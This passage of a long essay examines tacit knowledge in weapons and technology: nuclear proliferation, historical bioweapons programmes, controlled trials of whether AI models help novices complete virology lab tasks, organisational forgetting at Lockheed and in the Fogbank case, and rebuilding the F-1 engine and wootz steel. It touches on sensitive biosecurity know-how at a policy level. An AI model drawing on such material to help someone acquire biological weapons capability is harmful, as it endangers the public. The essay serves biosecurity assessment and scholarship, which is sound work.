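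Pakistan's experience suggests that copying can be slower than starting afresh. Montgomery reports in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the centrifuge plans Khan took from a European company were incomplete and inaccurate, and described a design the company had already abandoned. They also did not explain why the company's engineers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its version, while countries that developed a simpler machine of their own took an average of two. Pakistan's more complicated design and limited industry explain some of that gap. But a team that invents its own machine also knows why each part is the way it is, and can choose a design that suits its skills.

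Kemp thinks one remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose own institutions held them back. Management may also explain why later weapons projects did worse than earlier ones, even though textbooks and machines had improved. The political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven dedicated weapons projects that began before 1970. All of them succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and those took about 17 years.

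In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a review of Hymans's book on the subject, Hibbs (2013) argues that how leaders organise and manage their nuclear assets will probably determine whether they succeed. Later programmes also faced export controls and had to work in secret. The perfect early record covers only dedicated projects, and leaves out Sweden, Switzerland and several other countries that explored the possibility before losing interest. Bad management and missing technical know-how are competing explanations for failure, but they are hard to separate in practice, because people learn to run a large laboratory mainly by working in one, and a badly run laboratory will lose or misuse its skilled staff.

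Dennis, writing in a journal for intelligence officers, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. If a state has money, time and a civilian nuclear industry, and makes the bomb a priority, other states will have difficulty stopping it, as they did with North Korea. But the delay gives their diplomacy and economic pressure time to work.

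## Biological weapons and trials of AI help for novices

Every nuclear weapons programme had to spend heavily on fissile material. Biological weapons involve no equivalent expense, since organisms reproduce and many laboratories already own equipment for working with them. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, regard skill as one of the main barriers that remain for novices. If they are right, it matters how people can acquire that skill and whether an AI system can now supply it.

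Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She concluded that lack of specialised knowledge was the greatest barrier, partly because living organisms react unpredictably to handling and surroundings. She compared the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo (Adalja, 2015, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*). She disputes the common assumption that a programme's early stage, when it acquires what it needs, matters most.

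### Files, samples and visiting staff

Her main example, which she retells in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it, and a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had to produce it. The factory's staff received extensive written protocols and samples but could not make the weapon from them. They filled the gaps only when scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. They then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to the site. The transfer took five years, and the product still differed from the original. The Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site.

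The Stepnogorsk case comes closer than any of the nuclear cases to a fair test of how much documents can convey. The institute and the factory served the same state, which wanted the transfer to succeed, and the factory had samples as well as files. But the three years of adaptation suggest that the visitors could not have brought all the missing knowledge, because some of it depended on local conditions that nobody had yet studied. The history also relies heavily on the memories of weapons scientists, who may overestimate how much they were needed.

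Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes personal knowledge from communal knowledge, which a team creates and no member fully possesses. She says that communal knowledge tends to disappear when a team separates, so a weapons programme that recruited one former member could learn less than it expected, as did the companies that hired Toyota's experts.

Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. The cult had money, laboratories and some members with scientific training, but there is no record that its biological attacks made anyone ill. It had more success with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Lack of skill is only one explanation for the biological failures. In one attack the cult released a strain of bacteria that was harmless to people. Good technique would not have made the strain harmful, although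 a more experienced team might have recognised the problem. Secrecy also hindered the cult's work. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the prospect of an inspection or a police visit can be enough to make a covert programme stop work, move its equipment and perhaps destroy documents, and she counts Aum among her examples.

Kathleen Vogel, then at Cornell University, studied the people who assess the threat of biological weapons. Her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2012) covers Soviet anthrax, the mobile weapons laboratories that American officials wrongly believed Iraq had, and two experiments in synthesising genomes. According to Patel's report of a talk Vogel gave on the book, she complains that analysts concentrate on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge people need to use it.

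Vogel later studied how an American advisory board handled two teams' experiments on H5N1 bird flu. In work published by the Belfer Center, she found that the board could not assess the tacit knowledge behind the experiments, such as how the scientists had adapted standard techniques. Without that assessment, the board could not judge whether a terrorist group could repeat the experiments. Her finding leaves open how hard they would be to repeat.

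### How fast the barrier is eroding

Others think that suppliers and the internet are weakening the barrier. Kits, commercial services and automated equipment can take over steps that once needed a skilled technician, as machines did for copying DNA. Revill and Jefferson (2014) partly agree, arguing in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* that changes in science and technology, especially information and communications technology, have partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. But they also complain that discussions of weapons programmes often neglect the concept, which they call "somewhat slippery". Their middle position fits the sapphire measurements, where a film could have conveyed some but not all of the skill.

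In October 2026 Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. They also estimate that running a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, adapting one to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They add that basic competence can't be very rare, because American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

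These figures are based on the SecureBio scientists' own careers, and most of those graduates had teachers. Still, they fit the Soviet history rather well, since Stepnogorsk's three years of adaptation fall within the range Jia and colleagues give for such work. The two sides disagree mainly about which skills a dangerous outcome requires. Jia and colleagues think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic ones. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies to such arguments that an organism must still be developed into a weapon, and that each stage of that development needs its own expertise. A state that wants a dependable product in quantity faces more of those stages than a small group with lower ambitions, so the Soviet evidence may not show what a small group could do.

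### 153 novices and no teacher

Unlike files and videos, an AI system can respond when a novice describes a problem. That might overcome one of the difficulties on Collins's 2001 list, where the expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear. But a person at the next bench can also notice a mistake that the novice would never think to mention. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that instructions from an AI system are still only explicit knowledge, and that users without a background in the subject can't tell good ones from bad.

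Researchers at Los Alamos ran a small pilot to test whether such effects could be measured in a laboratory. They gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a common three-day task. Three of the five with an AI model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in four. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that an earlier version of the set-up, which used sound and video, repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their machines did not have.

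*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run with the research non-profit Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The organisers set goals but did not explain how to reach them, and they blocked email and messaging so nobody could consult an expert. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

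There were five tasks. Three of them, which the researchers called the core, stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a low-risk virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the completion rates:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
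| Core: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Final measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four people with AI completed the core, compared with five without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the results are consistent with AI having done anything from cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would have been to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from about 7 to 12 per cent.

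The secondary results lean towards some benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and those who managed to grow cells did so about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of the AI group grew cells, against 63 per cent of the others. That difference is statistically significant, but it is one such result among several comparisons, so it deserves some caution. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

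More than half of the internet-only group managed the cell-growing task in eight weeks, with no mentor and no AI. The researchers had expected it to be difficult, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor and have to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. These results support Revill and Jefferson's view that communications technology has replaced some personal contact, and SecureBio's estimate that people can pick up basic skills in weeks.

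No group in the trial had a human teacher, so the results show what AI added to websites and videos, but not how its help compared with that of an experienced colleague. In eight weeks, such a colleague might have raised the 7 per cent by a lot or by very little.

### Expert answers and novice results

The result surprised many specialists because models had done so well on written tests. One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94 per cent of virologists on practical troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). On average, these forecasters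 expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks.

Novices also do well with AI help when the whole task is written. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so novices were missing some of what the models could offer even on tasks that involved no lab work.

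An expert who writes a test question has already noticed the relevant facts and put them in the right words. A novice at the bench has to do both, then judge the answer and act on it. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants who used AI often could not recognise a wrong answer or think of the next question to ask. These participants' trust in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

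The main measure also required participants to complete all three core tasks, so good advice about one task may not change the final score. If success at each task had been independent, the rates in the table imply that about 2 per cent of participants with AI and 1 per cent without would have completed all three. The actual figures were higher, which suggests that a few capable people did well at every task.

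A lack of manual skill only partly explains why novices with AI help failed, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 study by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They went through participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task, in which the AI group did slightly worse. The task begins with choosing materials, which could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had ordered extra items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could work when they began their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) finished.

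The models had often given wrong advice about the choice. If all 60 people who ordered materials had planned correctly, and had done as well at the bench as those 29, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been more capable in other ways. Even so, better advice might have raised the success rate considerably without improving anyone's manual skill. The novices' failure to spot the errors also supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning, though the warning would matter less if a model made fewer errors.

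### What carries over to later models

The trial gives fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what an average novice could do in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about later models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and expect that future trials could find a larger benefit. Users may also get better at using the models, since two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, but this is hard to interpret because people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

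As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Written tests of laboratory judgment have given mixed results. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked what to do next. The agents interpreted past experiments well, but the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41 per cent of the criteria for the next step. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it, like Ryle's chess pupil. The criteria were based on what each laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but reasonable choice.

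Trained scientists use AI a great deal, but it seems to help them less in the laboratory too, according to a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Tacit knowledge may be part of the reason, but experiments also take time that advice cannot shorten.

It will be hard to run trials of this kind often enough to keep up with new models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR's author proposes repeating such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the written tests that developers can run on each new model between trials.

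## How organisations forget, and whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

A company can keep its factory, drawings and product and still get worse at making that product. Economists call this organisational forgetting, and they have measured it in a few industries that record how much labour each item takes. The measurements give some idea of how quickly skill declines when people stop using it, though none of these industries makes nuclear weapons.

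### Lockheed's stock of experience

Aircraft engineers have long used a rule of thumb that each time the number of planes built doubles, the labour and materials needed for each one fall by 20 per cent. By that rule a company never gets worse, because the number of planes it has built never falls. The economist Lanier Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), tested the rule against Lockheed's figures for the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner made between 1970 and 1984. The labour per plane fell steadily at first, and the 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose, reaching a second peak with the 181st plane in March 1980. Meanwhile, Lockheed's output had swung between 4 and 42 planes a year.

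Benkard treated experience as a stock that grows with production and shrinks with time:

Eₜ = δEₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

Here Eₜ is the company's experience in a given month, qₜ₋₁ is the number of planes it built the month before, and δ is the share of old experience it keeps from one month to the next. If δ is 1, the company forgets nothing. The labour needed for each plane, L, falls as experience grows. Leaving out a small effect of production speed, Benkard's preferred estimate is

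L ∝ E^(−0.63),

so doubling the stock cuts the labour by about 35 per cent. He put δ at 0.96. A loss of 4 per cent a month sounds small, but it leaves only 61 per cent of the stock after a year.

Suppose Lockheed had stopped production for three years after the 112th plane.

1. After 36 months it would have kept 0.96³⁶, or about 23 per cent, of its experience.
2. Labour per plane would have risen by a factor of 0.23^(−0.63), which is about 2.5.
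3. The next plane would have taken about 570,000 hours instead of 226,000.

The model also limits how much experience a company can build up through steady production. A company that builds 20 planes a year levels off at experience worth about 42 planes, because by then it forgets as fast as it learns. If it then stopped, the model implies that in less than eight years it would have no more experience than when it built its first plane. That is hard to believe of a company that still had its drawings and tools. Lockheed never stopped for nearly that long, so the estimates are a poor guide to long halts.

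Benkard considered other reasons for the rise in hours. Lockheed's machinists went on strike at the end of 1977, but the company was building few planes then, and the hours stayed high long afterwards. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on its payroll, the hours per plane should have been highest when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high. The company also introduced a shorter version of the plane in 1978. Benkard estimated that experience with one version helped about 70 per cent as much in building the other, and that the first of the new planes therefore took about 25 per cent more labour. This explains part of the rise, but he still found substantial forgetting after allowing for it.

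Individual workers may have forgotten very little. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often could not get the same people back. Its union contract also let senior workers claim vacancies and displace junior colleagues during layoffs, so one opening could put as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Benkard could not separate the effects of this turnover and reshuffling from workers forgetting through lack of practice. When he wrote, economists had documented organisational forgetting in only two other industries, shipbuilding and service franchises, which also depend heavily on labour and have high staff turnover. A weapons laboratory whose physicists stay for decades might forget much more slowly.

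Lockheed kept using the same plants, and presumably the same drawings, so most of what it lost was probably skill. It could always build the plane without reinventing anything, but the work took longer.

### When a community is too small

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed a way in which a community could lose a skill altogether, even though everyone tries to learn from the best practitioner. In his model, each new generation copies its most skilled elder. Most learners fall short of that person by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. But learners differ from one another, by an amount that depends on β, and occasionally one of them does better than the elder through luck or experiment. The next generation then copies that person. A larger group is more likely to contain such a learner, so the average skill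 changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. The average holds steady when the two terms cancel, which happens at a population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

A community needs about 1,670 learners to maintain a skill if α is eight times β, but only about 83 if α is five times β. A group of a few hundred could therefore keep improving its simple techniques while losing its difficult ones.

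Henrich devised the model to explain Tasmania. Rising seas separated the island from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Archaeologists have found bone tools in older Tasmanian sites but none from the last 3,500 years or so. Henrich estimated that about 800 Tasmanians were available to learn a given craft, which in his model is too few to sustain any skill with α more than about 7.3 times β. He rejected the idea that the climate had made more elaborate tools pointless, because people in colder Tierra del Fuego used nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. The Fuegians also outnumbered the Tasmanians and had contact with their neighbours to the north.

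In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute both Henrich's model and his account of Tasmania. They argue that the effect of population disappears if people copy the most common way of doing things, or if children learn only from their parents, as they mostly seem to in small societies. Henrich had shown that some learning from parents would slow the change without altering the break-even population, but that result still requires people to copy the best practitioner some of the time. Vaesen and colleagues add that a shrinking group can make up for lost talent by practising more. They write that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making only bone points, which took a few simple steps, and that they went on making baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder to make. Of eight studies that compared population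 with at least one other explanation for complex technology, six found no effect of population.

The objections are strong enough to rule out using Henrich's formula to predict when a laboratory will lose a skill. His model does show how a community can lose a skill even though its members want to keep it and go on teaching it. The result changes slowly with the number of learners, because the formula uses only the logarithm of that number. One American weapons designer described a fall in their number from about eighty to fifty, which would lower the result by only 0.47β. If the model applied to the designers at all, they would gain more from better teaching than from a few extra recruits.

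### The uninvention thesis

Most experts on nuclear policy have assumed that nobody can uninvent the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote prominent American scholars who wrote that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished". The two agree that much of the explicit knowledge is now permanently public. But they argue that if tacit knowledge is crucial to designing and producing nuclear weapons, and if all such work stops for long enough (they suggest two generations), that tacit knowledge might vanish. People could still make the weapons again, but copying the surviving objects, diagrams and instructions would not be enough, and they would "in a sense" have to reinvent them.

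MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify this argument in three ways. Later builders would know that a bomb is possible, and they might have some of the skills from related civilian or military work. They might also find a simpler route to a crude weapon than existing programmes took, though nobody is known to have tried such a route.

Even if nuclear weapons were uninvented, they could be built again. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and may add some stability. In a disarmed world with open borders and capable intelligence agencies, a government might take so long to rebuild its arsenal that others would notice before it finished. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not think lost skill alone would keep countries disarmed. Governments would also have to control fissile material and come to see their interests differently.

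Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes lasting disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and ideas about what the weapons mean. In his account, the erosion of tacit knowledge is one part of this unmaking.

The thesis depends on evidence that tacit knowledge was crucial, but the bomb's spread suggests that missing skill slowed newcomers more than it stopped them. Two generations is also a guess, since no country has stopped building nuclear weapons for that long and then tried to start again. Ordinary engineering would keep improving during the pause, as it did while gas centrifuges became easier to build, so reinventing the bomb could take less work than inventing it did.

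### Losing judgment without meaning to

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought it quite plausible that nuclear weapons could be uninvented by accident, even if no country disarmed. Nuclear tests had given designers a check on their judgment that did not depend on anyone's opinion. Without tests, designers would have to rely on computer models, and the designers who had seen their own predictions fail would gradually retire.

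This had happened briefly before, during a voluntary three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. The designers grew more confident in their computer programs. One recalled that people began to believe their calculations, and that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated one effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many of their existing weapons. Staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they now understood that problem well, but that the weapons of the time had been more forgiving than later ones.

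In 1993 Los Alamos invited 22 leading current and former staff to discuss the laboratory's future, and several worried about this loss of judgment. One said that "the scary part" was that plenty of people would certify untested designs, especially their own. If the worried staff are right, a laboratory could lose an important skill without noticing, because its people would still produce answers and feel sure of them. Lockheed's managers could at least tell that something was wrong from the hours each plane took.

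The United States stopped underground testing in 1992. A designer who was 30 then would be 64 in 2026, so few people with direct experience of tests can still be working. But outsiders would have trouble telling whether a laboratory had lost its judgment or replaced it with better science, because its staff might express the same confidence in either case.

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, replied to the uninvention thesis in 2007. He thought that MacKenzie and Spinardi had concentrated too much on the designers. The knowledge behind a weapon is spread over many specialties, and no single group has all of it. The specialties are connected by what Sims called "transactional" knowledge, which people use when they deal with colleagues in other fields. On this view, when testing ends, people take up other work, form new connections and learn different things, so the knowledge changes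 more than it disappears.

Sims's account helps explain why reshuffling workers could cost Lockheed so much even when the company kept them. It also suggests that Benkard's model, which treats experience as a single stock, is too simple for a laboratory, where one specialty may decline while another grows. But as a laboratory's knowledge changes, it may still lose knowledge that someone needs. It could, for example, become excellent at simulation and lose the ability to make a particular part.

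Sims disagrees with MacKenzie and Spinardi mainly about what happens while the laboratories stay open. Sims accepted that closing all of them would uninvent the bomb within a generation or two, which is close to MacKenzie and Spinardi's estimate. Both sides had spent a good deal of time among weapons scientists, but neither could test this prediction.

### Fogbank

In 2000 the United States began to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines, and needed a classified material called Fogbank that it had last made years before. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, leaving only a pilot plant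 that could make small amounts.

The NNSA knew this was one of the highest risks in the programme. According to GAO, it had already learned from an earlier refurbishment that past success with a process did not guarantee repeating it. It planned to practise in the pilot plant until a new plant opened in March 2005, which would give its staff two years to relearn the process. It also considered developing a substitute that would be easier to make, but dropped the idea in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident of doing so again. The Navy also preferred the original, which had been through nuclear tests.

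The new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with the final batches and launched an urgent effort, "Code Blue", across its laboratories and factories. The effort did not solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was not ready until September 2008. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on solving the production problems and $23 million on developing a substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. The total was a little over 2 per cent of what the NNSA then expected the W76 programme to cost.

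In a list of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied having lost the recipe for Fogbank. It said that restarting production of any complex material brings difficulties, and admitted only that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. By then it was making Fogbank successfully, and it described the new material as "as good as, if not better than, the original".

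Los Alamos later explained that the original material had depended on an impurity missing from the new production, which makes both accounts easier to accept. Nobody had recorded that the impurity mattered, because the people who first made Fogbank had not known. So the NNSA could have kept the recipe, followed it correctly and still made a different material.

The impurity resembles the short electrical lead that laser builders copied without knowing why it was short. Had the original staff stayed, they might have recognised sooner that the new batches looked or behaved wrongly, and known where to start looking. But if they did not know about the impurity, they could not have told their successors about it. In this respect, Fogbank is better evidence that a process can depend on something its operators have not noticed than that organisations forget.

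The staff eventually identified the impurity and could write it down, so the second attempt left the United States with a better explicit account of Fogbank than it had while it was making the material routinely. MacKenzie and Spinardi had warned that people who recover a lost skill may find it hard to tell whether they have the old one or a new one. The NNSA could show that the new Fogbank met its design requirements, but it could not run the nuclear tests that had given the Navy confidence in the original.

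GAO mostly blames bad management. The schedule for the new plant left no room for delay, although the site had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years. The NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over construction and could not settle the dispute. Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003, when the NNSA moved the money to other weapons, and resumed only in 2004. GAO notes that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the warhead's.

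This explanation of the delay is persuasive. Had the plant opened on time, the staff would probably have met the same trouble a year earlier and solved it before the deadline. But management cannot be the whole explanation, because the NNSA had set aside two years to relearn something it had once done routinely. Missing knowledge made the relearning necessary, and poor planning then left too little time for it. GAO was also investigating how well the agencies managed the refurbishments, so it concentrated on decisions that managers could have made differently.

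The same report describes an easier way around a lost capability. Another weapon, the B61 bomb, needed a material that the NNSA no longer manufactured, and the NNSA failed to make a substitute. But it could reuse the material from other B61 bombs once it began dismantling them, and it needed less because the government decided to keep far fewer of the bombs. A country with a large stock of old parts can put off relearning how to make them, though the parts will eventually run out or wear out.

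### The Rocky Flats records

Los Alamos has since taken on a bigger task, restoring the ability to make the plutonium cores of American warheads. Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made them until 1989. Los Alamos made about thirty for one type of warhead between 2007 and 2011 and then stopped, so it has had to build up the ability twice. In October 2024 the government accepted the first core from the second effort for use in the stockpile.

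The laboratory has been using the production records from Rocky Flats in this work while it trains new staff. It is better placed than the Fogbank team, who had few records. The case also gives some support to Sims, since an institution that stayed open could take over and adapt the work of one that had closed. But the slow return to production does not show how much the records leave out, because Los Alamos has also had to renovate old buildings and meet modern safety rules, and any factory has to train its recruits.

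After Fogbank, the new staff have reason to be cautious with such records. People who write down a working process will leave out details they haven't noticed, and those details may become important decades later when a supplier or piece of equipment changes. Veterans can sometimes help by remembering how the work was actually done, but a worker who was 30 when Rocky Flats stopped production would be 67 in 2026.

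## Rebuilding lost technologies: the F-1 engine, wootz steel and Roman concrete

People can stop making something because they lose the recipe, the skilled workers, the raw materials, the suppliers or the customers. Popular accounts treat the engine of the Moon rocket, the patterned steel of Damascus swords and the concrete of ancient Rome as lost technologies, but something different was lost in each case. Enough originals survived for later engineers and scientists to take apart and compare with their own attempts.

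### The F-1 engine and its drawings

Five F-1 engines, burning kerosene with liquid oxygen, lifted the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Forty years later, the F-1 was still the most powerful single-chamber liquid-fuelled rocket engine ever developed. Ars Technica's *How NASA brought the monstrous F-1 “moon rocket” engine back to life* (2013) reports that the design documents are still on file, and dismisses as an urban legend the popular story that nobody can build an F-1 today because NASA lost or threw away the plans.

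Demand for the engine disappeared first. NASA's next big project, the Space Shuttle, used hydrogen-burning engines and solid-fuel boosters, so for about thirty years the agency had no use for a giant kerosene engine. By 2012 it was designing a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, and considering liquid-fuelled boosters for it. In a status report on SpaceRef, NASA acknowledged that its youngest engineers had less experience with kerosene than with hydrogen. Nick Case and Erin Betts, two young engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, proposed to learn by taking an F-1 apart.

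The team chose an engine from December 1968 that had spent decades in storage after NASA cancelled its mission. The special tools for opening it no longer existed, so a scanning company mapped its exterior and the team designed new tools from the scan. One bolt needed its own adapter, which they printed from metal powder in less than half a day. They then scanned every part and assembled a computer model of the whole engine.

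The team learned things from the model that the drawings had left out. Workers had built each engine by hand, with thousands of welds, some of which took a day. According to Ars Technica, every engine had undocumented quirks. The injector, a metal plate that sprays propellant into the combustion chamber, had hundreds of hand-drilled holes. The team found a mark beside one hole where a worker had started drilling in the wrong place, stopped, moved over and carried on. The plate had stayed in an engine that was ready to fly. Betts said that engineers today might throw such a part away, and that she and her colleagues wanted to learn which imperfections were safe. The original staff had evidently made many such decisions, much as the laser builders had to decide how rough an electrode could be.

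Some parts of the F-1 were fully drawn but not fully understood. Early F-1s tended to explode on the test stand because the burning propellant began to rotate thousands of times a second. The designers solved this by attaching short metal barriers, called baffles, to the injector plate. They found the arrangement by trial and error, and R. H. Coates, the senior engineer on Case and Betts's team, said the team would now like to model the effect of removing a baffle. A drawing can show where every baffle goes, but an engineer who wants to change the design also needs to know which ones matter, and the original designers may not have known that.

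The team then decided to fire a gas generator, the small rocket whose exhaust drives the engine's fuel and oxidiser pumps. They took it from an F-1 that the Smithsonian had on display. The metal parts were in good condition, but every seal and gasket had hardened or rotted. Making new ones took a lot of chemistry because plastics had changed so much since the 1960s. *Blast from the Past* mentions a 20-second firing on 10 January 2013. Marshall ran eleven firings in that series and began another in February. NASA's *World’s Most Powerful Engine Blazes Path for Space Launch System Advanced Propulsion* describes the tests as a starting point for a new and more affordable engine.

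The firings showed that the old hardware still worked with new seals. Nobody tried to build a new F-1 from the drawings, so the firings did not show whether anyone could. Ars Technica argues that NASA would already have built one if the blueprints were enough, but this is weak evidence because NASA had not wanted the engine. The team also had advice from people at Rocketdyne, the original manufacturer, who had worked on the F-1 in the 1960s, so it is unclear how far the young engineers would have got without them.

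Dynetics and Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne were already competing to supply the new boosters, and they used the results in designing their engine, the F-1B. It was to perform about as well as the original, but its combustion chamber and nozzle would together have about 40 manufactured parts instead of 5,600. Machines would form large pieces from metal powder, so the companies would not have to train welders to match the work of the 1960s. NASA kept solid-fuel boosters, and the F-1B never flew.

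### What made the pattern in wootz steel

The best Damascus swords have swirling pale lines on a nearly black surface. Smiths made them from wootz, a steel with about 1.5 per cent carbon that Indian producers melted in closed crucibles and exported as cakes of roughly 2.3 kilograms. (People also use the name Damascus for a similar-looking steel that other smiths made by welding together layers of different steels.) Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch date the last high-quality blades to around 1750 in *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades*. Many of the swords survive, but the smiths, unlike the F-1's builders, left no usable instructions.

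The lines on a wootz blade are bands of tiny particles of iron carbide, a hard compound of iron and carbon. In the swords that Verhoeven and his co-authors examined, the bands lie about a twentieth of a millimetre apart. When a smith polishes the blade and etches it with a corrosive solution, the bands stay white and the steel around them turns dark. Many other old blades contain the same particles scattered at random and have no pattern.

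Metallurgists had worked out the chemistry and internal structure of wootz steel by the early twentieth century. Several announced methods of making it, but bladesmiths who tried these methods could not reproduce the blades. Kiel University's *The Great Verhoeven* describes how John Verhoeven, a metallurgist at Iowa State University, publicly challenged the best-known modern method in 1987. In an account published by Iowa State University, he recalls that a Florida bladesmith named Al Pendray telephoned him the following year. Pendray had been working on the problem for several years and had forged hundreds of ingots from a home-made furnace. He could make and forge the steel, and Verhoeven could examine it under a microscope.

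They required a new blade to match the old ones in chemical composition and internal structure as well as in appearance. By the 1990s they could make such blades repeatedly. They had followed the general method that earlier researchers described, but they had also worked out the heating times, the forging temperatures and, most importantly, which impurities the steel needed.

They discovered the role of impurities partly by accident. For some of their ingots they had used Sorel metal, a commercial iron made from a Canadian ore, which turned out to contain a few hundred parts per million of vanadium. Experiments then showed that 40 parts per million was enough to produce the bands. In a cake of wootz that comes to less than a tenth of a gram:

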